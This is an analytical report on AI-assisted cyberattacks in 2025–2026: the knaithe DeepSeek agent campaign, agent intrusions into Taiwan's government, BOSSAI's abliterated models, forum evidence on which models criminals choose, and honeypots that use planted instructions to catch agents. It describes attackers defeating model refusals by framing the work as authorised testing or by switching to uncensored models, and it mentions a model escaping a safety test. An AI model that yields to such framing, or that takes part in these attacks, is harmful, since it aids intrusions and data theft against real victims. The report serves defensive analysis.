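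For the attacks, knaithe used Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands on a computer and take instructions over Telegram. DeepSeek did the reasoning, including choosing targets, judging flaws and writing code.

### What the open server revealed

In response to a Telegram message, the agent started a small web server for sharing files. It shared the home directory, where knaithe kept almost everything, when it should have shared a separate folder. The server exposed attack scripts, target lists, typed commands, settings for several AI tools, API keys, and logs of the agent's sessions. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said the team could read the instructions knaithe had given the models and see the hacker "testing and trying various attacks".

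knaithe was more careful elsewhere, emptying folders of attack code after use and limiting what one AI tool stored locally. Unit 42 concludes that autonomous agents create a new risk for hackers, because someone working by hand would not have produced these records. People leave servers open too, but an agent's logs also contain its reasons for each step, so a mistake like this one tells investigators more.

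The files still had gaps. Unit 42 recovered the first instruction of the main session but not any later instructions knaithe may have typed. knaithe had also deleted a list of targets for one bulk attack, so the number of victims is uncertain.

### An autonomous attack that failed

The main session dates from 7 May 2026. DeepSeek began with a recently disclosed flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and downloaded attack code that someone else had published. It found 84 Langflow installations using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. Only one seemed vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack.

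DeepSeek then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, which companies use to automate routine tasks. FOFA listed about 647,000 installations worldwide, including 25,209 in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a page that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The log ends after DeepSeek scanned more than 50 others without success.

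Unit 42 calls this a narrow failure, since less well-protected systems would have been open to attack. Its estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes seems high, because ordinary scripts can quickly check the software version on 40 machines, and knaithe already had scanning scripts. It is more unusual that DeepSeek gave up on one product and picked another with no recorded instruction to do so. But it picked poorly. It chose n8n partly because the published attack code was popular on GitHub, and only later determined that the code wouldn't work on the systems it had found.

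Only manual attacks succeeded. knaithe stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, a confirmed success rate of about 3% across the more than 460 targets of both kinds of attack. One target was a government body in Malaysia, which knaithe attacked over several days. IT Brew counted only the three thefts as successes and quoted Piazza saying that most AI attacks the team sees "are not very successful". Within about two months of Unit 42's report, an attacker using AI had broken into several South Korean banks.

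### Which companies had the prompts

A hacker can combine an open-weight model with an open-source agent without running both privately. knaithe ran only the agent, Hermes Agent, privately. Unit 42 lists where each tool sent its requests, and those for DeepSeek went to the company's own API.

| Tool | Models | Where the requests went | What knaithe's files showed | What the company told Unit 42, as published |
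|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | Directly to DeepSeek | The main tool for autonomous attacks | Nothing |
| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax | Directly to Alibaba | Two sessions | Nothing |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming tool | GPT-5.4 | Through a proxy | Access to folders of attack code, but no chats | It refused some requests and disabled an account |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | Through the same proxy service | Ten entries, mostly connection tests | Nothing |

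Kimi comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot and GLM from its competitor Zhipu. Because knaithe used both through Alibaba's service, an investigator would need to ask Alibaba for those prompts, which Moonshot and Zhipu may never have received.

Unit 42 believes knaithe used the proxy to be harder to trace. Someone in Zhuhai might have needed one anyway, because American developers restrict access from China. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes a grey market of such proxies, known as "transfer stations". The advisory is about Chinese companies that copy the abilities of American models, but the proxies hide hackers in much the same way. DeepSeek could have traced knaithe more easily than OpenAI could, because knaithe's requests reached DeepSeek directly.

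DeepSeek's records could probably fill several gaps in Unit 42's account. The model had to receive knaithe's task and the results of earlier scans to plan its next step. If DeepSeek kept those requests, it may have records of sessions that Unit 42 never saw, and it could check whether other customers were running similar attacks. The API keys on the exposed server could identify the exact accounts. Unit 42 doesn't mention asking DeepSeek or Alibaba for help, so the companies may have been silent partly because nobody asked them.

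### What OpenAI added

OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After repeated attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's safety systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes is linked to the campaign.

OpenAI had already acted on activity that Unit 42 could barely see. knaithe's settings had kept Codex conversations off the exposed server but did not affect the records OpenAI keeps for safety purposes. OpenAI recognised and stopped at least some of the misuse, and later confirmed it to other defenders. DeepSeek, which handled far more of the autonomous attack, has disclosed nothing about it.

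OpenAI's disclosure was brief, however. Unit 42 doesn't give a date for the ban, describe the refused requests, or mention OpenAI warning any of knaithe's targets. It also noticed that the folders Codex could access matched some of the successful campaigns. Codex may therefore have helped with the manual attacks, perhaps through requests that looked like ordinary programming. OpenAI's statement about refusals doesn't rule this out, and only its logs could show whether it happened.

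According to Unit 42, safeguards on Western models probably led knaithe to choose DeepSeek. The refusals at OpenAI support that explanation, but the Claude Code history doesn't, because it contains no attack request that Claude could have refused. knaithe also had simpler reasons to prefer DeepSeek. It was available without a proxy, and 1DayNews already used it. But if Unit 42 is right, OpenAI's safeguards unintentionally helped move an attacker from a company that shares some information with defenders to one that apparently shares none.

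### What Chinese developers disclose

DeepSeek discloses little about how it handles misuse, as its Stanford scores showed, and less is known about Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The claim in *Dark models* that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal use comes from Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In Mehta and colleagues' list, none of the cases from provider logs came from a Chinese company. That fits the claim, but the list could easily miss a notice published in Chinese.

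A company can also ban hackers or report them to Chinese police without telling anyone abroad, so the public evidence supports a narrower claim than Lee's: these four companies have no known practice of publishing misuse cases or sharing indicators, such as attackers' IP addresses, with foreign defenders. The number of accounts they ban is unknown.

In other recent cases, investigators also learned that attackers were using Chinese models from the attackers' own records. In June 2026, the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing attack scripts, victims' source code and the operators' logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government and financial systems* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek to rework attack code and generate phishing pages. Their targets included government bodies in Thailand and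 Afghanistan.

The South Korean bank attacks took place in late September and early October. Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that they affected at least five lenders and exposed the data of about 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank alone. The security firm CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model to run ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated security testing. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate Claude Code sessions.

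CrowdStrike's best clue to the attacker's identity came from one of those sessions, in which the user asked for help with a security researcher's résumé. The details included an age of 26, a degree from South China University of Technology and a location in Maoming, Guangdong Province. But the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, so some or all of the details may be invented. Police had identified 28 IP addresses, most of which only hid the attacker's real location.

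An AI company's account records could help investigators check whether the résumé was genuine, but they would need to know which company to ask. Claude Code is a program for working with a model, and CrowdStrike's description suggests that the attacker had connected it to other companies' models. If so, Zhipu rather than Anthropic might have the record of the résumé request.

### What Chinese law requires

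*DeepSeek* (2025), from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, warns that the Chinese Communist Party is authorised to access data held by companies based in China. Armis' *China's AI Surge* (2025) goes further, claiming that the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help with intelligence work in secret and does not let them refuse. Armis sells security products and calls every Chinese AI platform a potential Trojan horse, so its account of the law warrants some caution. Neither publication specifies how long AI companies must keep prompts, which could determine whether any evidence remains when an investigator asks for it.

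These powers help the Chinese state but not Malaysian or South Korean investigators. Chinese police might have good reason to request knaithe's records, because the autonomous attacks targeted systems in China. But hackers working for the Chinese government would have little to fear from their own government reading their prompts.

Chinese companies may also be wary of sending such records abroad. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Chinese regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), Anthropic said the two companies had exchanged more than 35 million messages with Claude to improve their own models. Some of those messages were queries from real users, who didn't know an American company would receive them, and some concerned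 military facilities. The authorities were examining whether this broke China's rules on transferring data.

A company under that kind of scrutiny would probably hesitate to give a foreign security firm a customer's prompts. That doesn't explain why it couldn't publish the number of accounts it bans, or describe an attacker's methods without personal data. The investigation also implies that Anthropic may have a few prompts that hackers typed into DeepSeek, but defenders couldn't rely on that as a source.

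### Does Chinese AI make attacks harder to see and punish?

When DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in early 2025, Uren (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* that it would give Chinese espionage groups a capable model from their own country. Kang Lee focuses more on what defenders can see, and writes that hackers increasingly choose Chinese models because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards, and that attacks are harder to trace and stop because the models' developers don't report misuse. Lee cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5's claim, also covered in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting such tools.

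The knaithe case supports Lee on visibility. DeepSeek was the main model in the autonomous attacks, and Unit 42 could study them only because of an accident. But open weights did not cause the problem, because knaithe's prompts went to DeepSeek's servers, just as a ChatGPT user's prompts go to OpenAI's. Defenders would have known just as little if DeepSeek had never released its weights, and much more if it had investigated the account and shared its findings. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 partly because, as Egan and Nie point out, it has staff who monitor its platform for abuse. Outsiders don't know whether anyone at DeepSeek was doing the same.

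Open weights would matter more if DeepSeek became stricter, because a customer banned from its API could download the same model and run it privately, which isn't possible with GPT-5.4. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China warn that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer found that this model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees have reason to stress the danger because they want the United States to rely less on Chinese AI, but the US standards agency NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

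Hackers have little reason to take on the equipment and effort of running a large model privately when DeepSeek doesn't seem to report its customers. If DeepSeek started banning hackers and publishing cases, some would probably move to private copies. Others might stay for convenience, as some Chinese influence operators have stayed with ChatGPT despite repeated bans. Defenders would learn more about the hackers who stayed, but would still know very little about the rest.

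Lee's claim that Chinese AI makes attackers harder to punish is less convincing. One of Lee's examples involves QTFY, the FBI's name for a group of Chinese contractors. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the domains behind the group's scanning platform and relay network. Although human engineers built both systems, the group operated for eight years and broke into US energy laboratories before the seizure. Investigators still identified the company behind the group and clients that included China's Ministry of State Security. In knaithe's case, Unit 42 worked out a city and an online identity without DeepSeek's help. DeepSeek's records might add a name, but an arrest in Zhuhai would still depend on the Chinese police.

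## Attacks on Taiwan where the AI model could not be identified

Unit 42 could name DeepSeek as knaithe's main model because the hacker's settings and session logs were on an open server. Investigators of several attacks on Taiwan in 2026 also obtained attackers' files, but the public still doesn't know which models the attackers mainly used. In the most serious of these attacks, defenders learned which systems the intruders entered, what they took and which weaknesses they used without identifying the model.

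### Four days in July

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream reported a break-in at what it described only as a government in Asia. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed that Taiwan was the target. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, AI agents attacked in 12 waves from 1 to 4 July. They started from a single government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) adds that 84 of the 85 accounts gave access to internal systems with no further check.

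Accounts differ on how far the agents went beyond the government. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that they moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld says only that they scanned organisations like these for the same weaknesses.

The ministry noticed unusual activity in July through its own monitoring and began sending out warnings on 20 July. It concluded that the attack came from overseas and combined conventional hacking with AI agents, including one called OpenClaw. Most of the public detail, however, comes from the attackers' own working files. TechRadar reports that Dream found an archive of 1,395 files online while routinely monitoring criminal activity. The archive included the agents' logs and status reports.

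The ministry's network records could show a login but not why an agent had tried it. The archive showed that the agents scored each possible line of attack before starting. The score was presumably the share of steps already confirmed, multiplied by the chance of meeting no insurmountable obstacle. SecureWorld describes it as using the chance of meeting one, which would favour hopeless plans. The agents gave their most successful plan a 99% chance. One successful plan is weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable, though SecureWorld treats the 98.8% of accounts that worked (84 of 85) as confirmation. The agents also discarded seven false findings, including a supposed database flaw that was actually a slow response from a mail server.

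The attackers built their system from OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, neither of which is a model. The fact that knaithe used DeepSeek with Hermes Agent doesn't mean these attackers did. SecureWorld names the two programs but no model. Tenable lists DeepSeek among the tools shared by the three attackers it compares, but its description of the Taiwan attack mentions only Hermes Agent and OpenClaw.

TechRadar writes that the attackers used eight open-source AI models, but SecureWorld and Tenable describe up to eight agents working at once, which could all have run on one model. SecureWorld also reports that the underlying models refused until the operators presented the work as an authorised security test. The refusals do little to identify the models, because many open-weight models also refuse such requests unless someone has altered them. The archive may have contained no model settings, or Dream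 may have decided not to publish them.

The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Dream found Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, in the operators' internal reports, and it also found Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan. SecureWorld says the Traditional text was in the attackers' analysis of their targets, but Tenable says it was in the stolen data. If Tenable is right, only the Simplified text is a clue to who the operators are. Tenable considers a contractor close to the Chinese state, or a patriotic hacker, slightly more likely than the state itself, and it also considered whether someone had planted the clues. No company besides Dream has published an analysis of the archive.

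### Did DeepSeek double the number of attacks?

The TeamT5 claim that Kang Lee cited appeared in the same month. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated news report, TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development.

The published claim omits how many attacks TeamT5 counted before and after, and over what period. "Since they began" could mean a different date for each group. It's also unclear what TeamT5 counts as one attack. A campaign against 20 companies could be one attack or 20, and AI makes it easier to add targets to a campaign.

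TeamT5 can also count only the attacks it finds. If the real number rose by half while the share it detected rose from 40% to 55%, its count would more than double (1.5 × 55/40 ≈ 2.06). TeamT5 may well have corrected for this, but the public claim does not show that it did.

Official figures from Taiwan don't settle the question. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against critical infrastructure in 2025, up 6%, and that attacks on the energy sector rose tenfold. Automated probes that achieve nothing probably make up most of the bureau's total, so it could stay nearly flat while serious attacks doubled. The gap between the 6% and tenfold increases also shows how much the answer depends on what is counted.

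TeamT5's evidence that the groups used AI is better than its evidence of growth. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs that show hackers linked to the Chinese government using DeepSeek during their operations. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploits, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 IP addresses and map a company's web domains. For a third group, Huapi, the researchers knew only that it had used a Chinese model, "likely DeepSeek", to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. They said they could not always identify the model.

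DeepSeek could be overrepresented in the cases where the model is known, because a script that calls its API contains the company's web address, which investigators can read if they find the script. A hacker who asks a chatbot for code in a browser and pastes in the answer may leave no such trace. Calling the API also sends the prompts to DeepSeek, but it's unclear from the news report whether the groups used the company's service or ran their own copies of the model.

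Some Chinese hackers used American models. A group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and used Claude Code to move around inside its network. The Taiwanese firm CyCraft found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a startup of about ten people that sells hacking software. In one attack on a Western think tank, the startup's staff copied an employee's database from the messaging app Signal and asked ChatGPT to help build a tool to decrypt it. The startup had at least four hacking groups as customers. One of them overlaps with Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

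These cases make it harder to attribute any growth in attacks to DeepSeek or to open-weight models. Even if attacks did double after Chinese groups adopted AI, they might have doubled anyway because the government ordered more of them, more contractors entered the business, or companies like this startup sold better conventional tools. A convincing comparison would need the date when each group adopted AI, the number of its attacks before and after, and the same figures for groups that had not adopted it. TeamT5 might be able to collect some of this data, but it would be hard to show that any Chinese group was not using AI in 2026.

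### BOSSAI's altered models

In the third case, investigators did learn what kind of model the attacker used. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a network of 12 AI agents that someone in Taiwan used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the agents collected data from or gained access to about ten of the targets, including a system holding emergency dispatch records for seven Taipei districts.

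Acronis, a Swiss security firm, found the attacker's server, which at first looked like a badly configured development machine. It contained more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, typed commands, attack tools and victims' data. The best evidence on Kimsuky and knaithe also came from the attackers' own equipment.

The conversations showed that the attacker had used commercial models to build and maintain the system, but the models repeatedly refused to look for or exploit weaknesses. Several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese commercial open-weight models also refused, and even lectured the attacker about cyber law. This may conflict with TeamT5's view that DeepSeek has very weak safeguards against hacking, though Acronis doesn't say in its summary whether DeepSeek was among the models that refused.

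The attacker then turned to "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and ran the attacking agents almost entirely on them. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system had both local graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and rented computing. No model provider would have received the prompts from the attacks. The providers of the commercial models would have had the prompts used to build the system and the requests their models refused, if they kept them, and could have noticed that one customer was building something suspicious.

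Acronis' summary gives only the type of the altered models, not their names, but that is still more useful than what the public knows about the July attack. It shows that safeguards hindered this attacker, because the altered models were less effective and ran on limited computing power. The agents reported flaws that didn't exist and mistook failed tests for successes. One of the attacker's testing tools was wrong about more than half of the flaws it rated high or critical. The agents also couldn't communicate with each other, so the attacker had to paste one agent's report into another.

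In the July attack, by contrast, the agents caught seven of their own errors. The July attackers may have had a better model, or they may just have written better instructions, since their system checked each finding several times before accepting it. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing which models the attackers used.

Acronis learned less from its files about the people involved. It was highly confident that one person in the city of Hualien ran the system, and it saw no clear motive except money. Twelve days later, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced three suspects, surnamed Chang, Lin and Lee. *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026) reports that, according to the bureau, they had used BOSSAI since April to steal records of cardiac arrests and sold them to funeral companies, which could then reach grieving families before their competitors. Officers searched homes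 in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan and seized computers and phones.

The two accounts may be compatible, since one person could have run the agents while others found customers. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) points out that Acronis' evidence doesn't prove that the suspects took part in every attack made with BOSSAI. The courts had approved the detention of two of the suspects, and nobody had been convicted.

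The police did not need the model's name either. *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026) reports that the case came to light because funeral workers clashed with a family at the scene of a death in September. That clash led investigators to the buyers, although Acronis had far more information about the AI.

### How investigators recognise an agent

The findings in all three cases depended at least partly on the attackers' own files or scripts. An organisation that has just been attacked usually has only its own records, and must infer from what happened whether an AI agent was involved.

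The most convincing sign of an AI agent is recovery from an unexpected error. A conventional script usually stops or repeats itself when something goes wrong that its author didn't foresee. An agent can read the error message, work out the cause and write new code. Tenable cites an example from the security firm Sysdig's investigation of JadePuffer, the ransomware operation run by a language model. The agent tried to add a login to a system but failed because a piece of software was missing. It identified the problem and sent corrected commands within 31 seconds. A human expert might have found the same solution, but probably not that fast.

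| Sign in the victim's records | Why it suggests an agent | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Commands arrive faster than a person could type them | An ordinary script |
| Parallel activity | Several lines of attack run at once, and a discovery in one changes the others | A team of people sharing results |
| Error recovery | New code deals with an unforeseen problem within seconds | A script whose author prepared for that error |
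| Comments in code | The code explains itself like a textbook or includes invented details | A beginner, or code copied from a tutorial |

Several signs together are better evidence than one, but some add little to others. A fast script that attacks many machines will show both speed and parallel activity, so seeing both shouldn't make an analyst much more confident that the attacker is an AI agent than seeing one. Error recovery is more useful because scripts rarely manage it. Tenable also warns that traffic from attacking agents looks much like legitimate security testing, which more companies now do with AI, so an alert may come from the company's own testers.

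None of the four signs reliably identifies the model. Speed depends on the hardware and the attacker's program as well as the model. The attacker chooses the number of parallel agents. Many models write similar comments, partly because their developers train them on much of the same public code. A model's ability to recover from errors depends on how the surrounding program feeds errors back to it. An exceptionally clever recovery might rule out a weak model, but many models can now manage one.

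Shared tools also make it harder to tell attackers apart. Tenable compared the July attackers, knaithe, and JadePuffer, which have no known connection, and found that their abilities looked strikingly similar. It concludes that free AI agent programs impose the same habits on everyone who uses them. If Tenable is right, analysts will have to rely less on habits and more on things the agent program doesn't determine, such as servers, language, and choice of targets. But three attackers are a small sample, and one of the seven incidents in Tenable's wider "cluster" was a model's escape from a safety test rather than an attack by anyone.

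Defenders can still use conventional clues to connect attacks. Trend Micro tracks a group that used an AI agent to help it break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Leaked conversations revealed the agent's part in the attacks. Trend Micro then used technical indicators from another report to confirm that it was tracking the same group.

### Decoys for AI agents

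Defenders can test an intruder as well as watch it. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real use, so anyone who tries to break into it is probably an attacker or a researcher scanning the internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, updated in 2025) describes one that Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies AI risks, adapted to look for AI agents.

The decoy displays text containing an instruction in English. An ordinary script ignores the instruction, but a language model may follow it. A curious person could follow it too, so the researchers also measured how quickly the answer came. An intruder that follows the instruction faster than a person could read and type is probably an AI agent.

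In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents, about one per million attempts. MIT Technology Review reported that by April 2025 the total had passed 11 million attempts and Palisade had confirmed two of the eight as agents.

Finding something so rare requires a very low rate of false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 100,000, it would have produced about 81 false alarms among Palisade's 8.1 million attempts. Even if all eight suspects were real, they would have made up only 9% of the alerts. Palisade's combination of two tests appears to have done far better, but its error rate is unknown because nobody could check who or what made the millions of attempts it didn't flag. An agent that noticed the trap or took longer to think would have been counted as an ordinary attacker.

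These counts are from a time when few attackers used autonomous agents, so they are weak evidence of how common agents were by late 2026. Decoys at random internet addresses also mostly attract attackers who scan everything. The July operation started from a particular government portal and would probably never have reached such a decoy. A government could put decoys inside its own network, where an agent exploring connected systems might find them.

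A decoy could also ask the agent which model it is, but the answer would be a lead at best. The model behind CopyCop's fake news sites reported a training cutoff that didn't match any obvious candidate, and the person running an agent can tell it to give a false name. An altered copy of a model may also answer differently from the original. Honeypots can therefore help show that an attacker is using a language model, but they can't reliably show which one.

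### When the model's name matters

Defenders can block most of this behaviour without knowing which model the attackers used. The July attackers relied on guessable passwords, test features left on live systems and a login service that other systems trusted too readily. Fixing these would have stopped a human hacker as well. Tenable recommends watching for large numbers of login attempts and for scans of many connected systems within minutes. *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Switzerland responded to its first such attacks in November by urging organisations to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours. That advice is equally good whether the attacker uses Claude, DeepSeek or an altered model on their own computer.

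Governments setting policy on AI models need to know which kind of model the July attackers used and how they ran it, and they cannot tell from the 85 compromised accounts. If the attackers used a closed model, its safeguards failed, and its developer may still have the prompts and be able to close the account. If they used DeepSeek's own service, Taiwan could ask DeepSeek for records, though it would be unlikely to get an answer. If they ran an altered model privately, there would be no provider to ask, and the case would bear on whether developers should release open-weight models at all.

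Estimating how much AI helped the attackers is harder still, because it requires knowing what they would have achieved without it. Researchers could run the same agent program on a copy of the victim's network with the attackers' model and then with a weaker one, and compare both with conventional scripts. If the scripts did nearly as well, the model added little. If only the attackers' model succeeded, its release or its safeguards would deserve most of the attention. Nobody can run that test on the July attack without knowing which model the attackers used. Dream could help by saying whether the archive contains any model settings, even if it doesn't publish them.

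## Which models criminals choose, and why

BOSSAI's operator and knaithe both relied mainly on open-weight models, but two cases can't show whether criminals in general are leaving closed ones. On 23 June 2026, the American security firm ReliaQuest (2026) announced that "criminal preference has shifted toward uncensored open-weight models". Uncensored models, like the altered ones behind BOSSAI, refuse few or no requests. Six weeks later, Cisco Talos published a study of prompts that hackers had typed into AI tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which covered the study, reported that hackers were using "mostly closed AI models".

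If ReliaQuest is right, provider logs are already losing much of their value. But neither firm published a count of criminals using each kind of model, and each firm's conclusion depends a good deal on how it gathered its evidence.

### ReliaQuest's forum evidence

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, part of ReliaQuest's full report, is more cautious than the press release and says only that the preference "appears to be shifting". Forum users complained that closed models refuse more with every update. They liked open-weight models such as Qwen, Mistral and Dolphin (a family of models retrained to refuse less) because these behave predictably, can run privately and don't depend on a company that may end the session. Many accepted weaker performance in return.

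In one of ReliaQuest's examples, a member of a Russian-language forum recommends uncensored models. Others are threads that rank such models. ReliaQuest gives no number of posts, users or forums, and no comparable figure for an earlier year. Its evidence shows that some criminals prefer open-weight models and why, but it would need measurements from at least two points in time to show a shift.

One forum user quoted in the press release actually recommended closed models. The press release quotes the user as saying that the smartest model is useless to criminals if they can't get past its restrictions, then describes the claimed move to open-weight models. But in the full post, the user called special accounts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meant for vetted security teams, "the only stable option". Several people asked how to get one, and a seller raised the price from $140 to as much as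 $600. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, but the interest in them suggests that plenty of forum users still want closed models.

### Logs from attackers' computers

Talos had better evidence of actual use, because it collected prompt histories and project files that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The files came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers included one who controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions and a French speaker who scanned 9,180 internet addresses and collected data from 54 systems.

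However, Talos was looking for the files that cloud-based AI tools leave behind. A hacker who used only a local model was unlikely to appear in its collection, so it can't show how common local models are. Talos also doesn't say how many hackers the collection covers, and all of them had been careless enough to expose their files. Even a Claude Code log may record the use of another company's model, as apparently happened in the South Korean bank attacks.

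Researchers could compare the two kinds of use more fairly, at least among careless attackers, by also searching the same kind of exposed machine for the chat files and command histories that local runners leave behind. No such comparison appears to be public.

Talos observed one hacker switch models, a Spanish speaker who used an AI agent to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused, and the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before changing to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent then copied an app's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records. Talos does not name either model or say where the second one ran, so a hosting company may have received those prompts. The switch didn't hide the hacker from Talos, which recovered the agent's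 files from before and after the change.

OALABS, a malware research group, found a hacker who had stayed with closed models. According to *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the group recovered records of more than 1,000 sessions with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, along with evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. Across these sessions, Claude reported nine policy violations and Codex reported one. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that most of the violations came when the hacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The logs don't show whether the hacker made any.

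Ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions is less than 1%. The models may have declined other requests in ordinary conversation without reporting a violation, but this hacker had little reason to look for an alternative.

Other capable attackers made the same choice. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* describes Gambit Security's finding that one person used those two products to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic described a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who had each used Claude to attack multiple victims. Anthropic can report only on people who use Claude, though, so its cases show that some attackers stayed with Claude but not how many left.

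### Criminal chatbots

Criminals can also buy AI products made for crime, and they often can't tell which model they are paying for. Xanthorox, for example, turned out to rely on commercial models. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports on a study of criminal forums, where many of the advertised products were "wrappers", programs that pass the customer's requests to a mainstream model. Some customers worried that the sellers were secretly keeping logs.

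A customer of such a service may think they are avoiding OpenAI and Google when their prompts still go to one of them. That company would see the prompts under the seller's account, mixed with those of other customers. It might recognise the seller as an abuser but struggle to tell the customers apart.

Some criminal chatbots do run on open-weight models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes one whose apparent developers closed it and admitted in 2024 that it was based on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download. The developers complained that the press had made it sound much more powerful than it was. So investigators who find a receipt for a criminal chatbot still have to find out which model it ran on before they know whether any AI company has records.

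These products also attract more publicity than customers. Hughes and colleagues found little discussion of anyone using them successfully, and interest has declined since early 2024, partly because forum users turned to mainstream models. ReliaQuest found a copy of WormGPT, the best-known brand, on sale for as little as $15 a month.

### What forum studies can and can't measure

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), the study that found the wrappers, searched a security company's collection of forum posts from January to July 2025. From the 12,707 threads returned, it kept 163 relevant conversations among 1,661 people. WormGPT accounted for 26% of the mentions of criminal AI products, FraudGPT for 18% and DarkGPT for 16%. Users doubted that AI worked well and worried about what it would do to their businesses and their own security.

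The study is now mainly useful as history because its last conversation took place four months before the November 2025 release of Opus 4.5, the model the OALABS hacker used. Paquette also works for Flare Systems, which supplied the data and the AI-assisted search tools, although the researchers analysed the conversations by hand.

Hughes and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 97,895 forum threads, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort all the threads by topic and read about 3,200 closely. Forum users mostly preferred mainstream AI products. From late 2024 they grew frustrated as closed models became harder to misuse, and some began discussing downloaded models, which they found slower and much less useful. Many also reported that DeepSeek refused less than American models. When the researchers extended the data to July 2026, they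 found that mentions of Claude had risen rapidly early that year, which is hard to reconcile with a general move away from closed models.

*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, covers more than 7,400 posts, over 77% of them about getting around restrictions in public AI models. Flashpoint, an American threat intelligence company, counted more than 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026 and concluded that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI.

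| Source | Material | What it suggests about model choice | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | 163 conversations, January to July 2025 | Interest in both mainstream and criminal products | It predates the current models |
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 | Most users prefer mainstream products | Skilled gangs and state hackers may not post on these forums |
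| BI.ZONE | More than 7,400 posts | Many users are still trying to use restricted models | People post about problems, and a satisfied user of a local model has none to report |
| ReliaQuest | Number of posts not given | Preference is moving to open-weight models | Selected posts can't establish a trend |
| Flashpoint | More than 22 million posts, January to June 2026 | Open-source AI is easy to get | The total includes advertisements, and access isn't the same as use |

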